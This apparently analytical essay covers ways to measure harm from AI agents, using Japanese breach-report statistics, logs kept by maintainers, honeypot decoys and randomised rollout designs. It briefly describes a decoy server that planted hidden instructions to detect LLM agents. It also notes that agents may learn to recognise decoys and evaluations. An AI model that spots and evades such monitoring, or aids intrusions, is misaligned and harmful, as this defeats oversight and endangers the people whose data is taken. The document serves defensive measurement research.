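The US has no general federal duty to report harm from AI systems, though some products have their own rules, such as NHTSA's order for automated vehicles. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required the largest developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, which is unusual and useful for bystanders. But the law covers catastrophic risks, so a flooded code project or a defamed volunteer would not qualify.

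EU data protection law requires organizations to notify regulators of most personal data breaches within 72 hours, whether a person or an agent caused them. Japan has a similar requirement, and its breach reports provide striking figures on possible harm from AI agents.

### Japan's 830 breach reports

If a hacker uses a software agent to steal personal data, the people whose data the hacker steals are bystanders. *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a short table from Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission, gives the number of data breaches caused by unauthorized access that companies reported each month.

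| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports of over 1 million people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

The daily rate in October was about nine times the rate from April to June, which was about 64% higher than the previous fiscal year's average. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by the staff of Nippon.com, gives 1,256 reports for that year, or 3.4 a day, and says many of the breaches are thought to involve AI tools.

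The table is a surveillance signal, meaning a count that rises enough to need an explanation. It has no control group, and the rise has at least three possible explanations: more attacks, more reports per attack, and greater willingness to look for breaches and report them.

An increase in breach reports could be largely due to more reports per attack. The commission notes that when a company hires a contractor to handle its data, both may report the same breach. An earlier Japanese series, JIPDEC's *2024年度 個人情報の取扱いにおける事故報告集計結果* (2025), shows how large this effect can be. Among companies in a privacy certification scheme, accidents involving unauthorized access fell from 670 to 346 in a year because an attack on one shared system had hit many companies in the earlier year. Without those reports, the two years were about level.

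Shared systems have since become a bigger target. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), a Jiji Press story about a survey by MM Research Institute, reports that breaches at cloud service providers rose from fewer than 10 a month before the autumn to 52 in November. One attack that month, on Plaid's KARTE service, led to breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each company had filed a report, that attack alone would have produced more reports than the commission received from April to mid-October.

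Publicity may also have encouraged companies to check their systems. ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026) reports that a minister warned the public on October 6, ministries met on October 8, and businesses received a warning on October 9. The commission published its own warning on October 7. Companies must report a breach within three to five days of discovering it, so a company that read a warning and then found a break-in from August would add to October's count.

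The largest breaches suggest that attacks really did increase. Reports of breaches affecting more than a million people rose from 7 in the 91 days of spring to 22 in 16 days, about 18 times the daily rate. Breaches of that size are hard to hide, so a change in reporting habits is a poor explanation for the rise, though double reporting could still have inflated it.

For example, if each attack produced twice as many reports in October as in spring, and companies were 1.5 times as likely to find and report a breach, the true rise in attacks would be 9.2 ÷ (2 × 1.5), or about threefold. This follows the same logic as the bias formula for crash records.

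The regulator could narrow this down by asking companies for the date of each break-in, which would separate new attacks from old ones found late, and an identification number for each attack, which would let analysts merge reports from a contractor and its clients. Ordinary mistakes, such as sending documents to the wrong person, could serve as a second control, like the sick hedgehogs in German rescue centers. *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025* gives 17,139 reports from private organizations, so hacking is a small part of the total. If reports of ordinary mistakes also jumped in October, companies had probably become more willing to report in general. If those reports stayed level, publicity about hacking might still have raised hacking reports alone.

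### How much of the rise is due to AI

Japan's National Cybersecurity Office considers it highly likely that the attackers behind a series of data leaks used AI to find and break into targets, according to ScanNetSecurity. The attackers systematically searched public web systems for databases and took personal data within a fairly short time. This fits an automated campaign, but ordinary scripts can also scan the web. The office also found several cases of companies neglecting basic protections (梅林, 2026, *政府、相次ぐ情報漏えいで事業者に注意喚起 「基本的な対策が不十分」な事例を複数確認*).

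Even if every attacker used AI, some would have broken in without it, only more slowly, so estimating the share of breaches due to AI requires a benchmark. Unlike robotaxis, AI tools became available to attackers almost everywhere at once, so no neighboring country makes a clean control. *올해 개인정보 유출신고, 작년 건수 2배 넘어* (유, 2026) reports that South Korea's breach reports in 2026 have also more than doubled compared with the year before. Comparing Japan with South Korea would therefore subtract part of the effect the comparison was meant to measure. But the Korean rise does make it less plausible that a purely Japanese change in reporting habits explains Japan's increase.

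Investigators could get better evidence by comparing AI companies' misuse logs with the times and targets of breaches, although attackers who run open models on their own machines would not appear in those logs. They could also check whether breaches rose most where AI gives attackers the greatest advantage, for example in obscure software that few people had bothered to attack by hand.

### Logs and queues of the people affected

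Without the operators' cooperation, website owners and code maintainers can measure the burden that software agents place on them. Website owners can record requests, server costs and outages, and maintainers can record how many submissions arrive and how long volunteers spend on each. The unit of exposure is then one site or project observed for a week, similar to a kilometre of road observed for a year.

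Identifying which submissions come from agents is the weak point. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submissions come from agents, and a maintainer correctly labels 40 of them but also labels 95 of the 950 human submissions as agents' work. About 70% of the submissions labeled as agents' work are then from people. When agents are rare, even a fairly accurate maintainer can't produce a useful estimate of how they behave. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the total burden on a project. If a project gets twice as many submissions and needs twice as many hours to review them, it has a problem, whoever sent them. Researchers can then compare this change with the change at projects that agents can't reach, such as those that accept submissions only from known members.

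Selection also biases these records. People tend to start logging after an unusually bad month, and the next month will probably be better by regression to the mean. The projects that publish their figures are also likely to be those with the worst experiences. A research group could avoid both problems by paying a few hundred randomly chosen projects and sites to keep the same records for several years.

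### Decoy systems

A decoy, which security researchers call a honeypot, is a server, mailbox or web page that exists only to record who contacts it. It has no legitimate visitors, so every contact is unsolicited. Researchers can leave decoys unchanged for years and count contacts per decoy per day.

In 2024, the nonprofit Palisade Research began using a decoy server to detect attacks by AI agents. The server contained hidden instructions that a language model would tend to follow and a simple script would ignore. In three months it recorded about eight million attacks, of which eight looked like the work of AI agents. Agents are far more common now, so the count is mainly useful as a baseline. It is also a minimum, because an agent that ignored the instructions would have looked like an ordinary script.

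Decoys would help interpret the Japanese figures, because a minister's speech can make victims more willing to report attacks but doesn't affect what decoys record. If attacks on decoys in Japan had stayed flat while reports rose ninefold, most of the rise would probably have come from reporting or from shared systems. Detecting a doubling in visits takes about 12 expected events, so if an agent visits each decoy once every 50 days, 20 decoys could detect it in a month. This assumes that visits are independent. If one attacker scans all 20 decoys in an afternoon, those visits are closer to a single event.

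Decoys record attempted attacks rather than harm, and they miss attackers who choose their victims carefully. Agents may also learn to recognize decoys, as some models already recognize evaluations. The count of attempts would then fall even though real victims were no safer. Researchers can check for this by setting up new decoys at random times and comparing how often the new and old ones are attacked. Decoy code projects need extra care because human volunteers might waste time on them.

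### Held-back regions and recipients

A company could release an agent in some regions first and compare harm there with harm in regions still waiting, as with a phased robotaxi rollout. Companies already stagger releases by region. OpenAI, for example, launched its ChatGPT agent in July 2025 but not in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. But legal and commercial considerations usually determine which regions wait, so the split is not random. Harm can also reach the waiting regions, because an agent working for someone in Texas can email someone in Berlin on the first day.

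A better design would restrict which outsiders the agent can contact instead of who can use it. The company would let everyone use the agent but block it from contacting a random set of outside websites or code projects, and researchers would compare the burden on that set with the burden on the rest. Random selection removes confounding, and the outsiders need not know which group they are in.

If one company's agents caused only a small part of the burden, the effect of barring them would be hard to detect. Suppose each code project gets 200 submissions a month, 10 of them from this company's agents. A project closed to those agents would get 190, a difference too small to distinguish from chance variation at any single project. About 30 projects in each group would give 80% power over one month if the counts followed a Poisson distribution, and more would be needed if they varied more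 widely.

Agents could also redirect blocked submissions to open projects. If they redirected all of them, and the groups were the same size, each barred project would get 10 fewer submissions and each open one 10 more. The study would then estimate the burden at 20 submissions per project, twice the true figure. Researchers can detect this by keeping a third group of projects that redirected submissions are unlikely to reach, such as projects in a different programming language.
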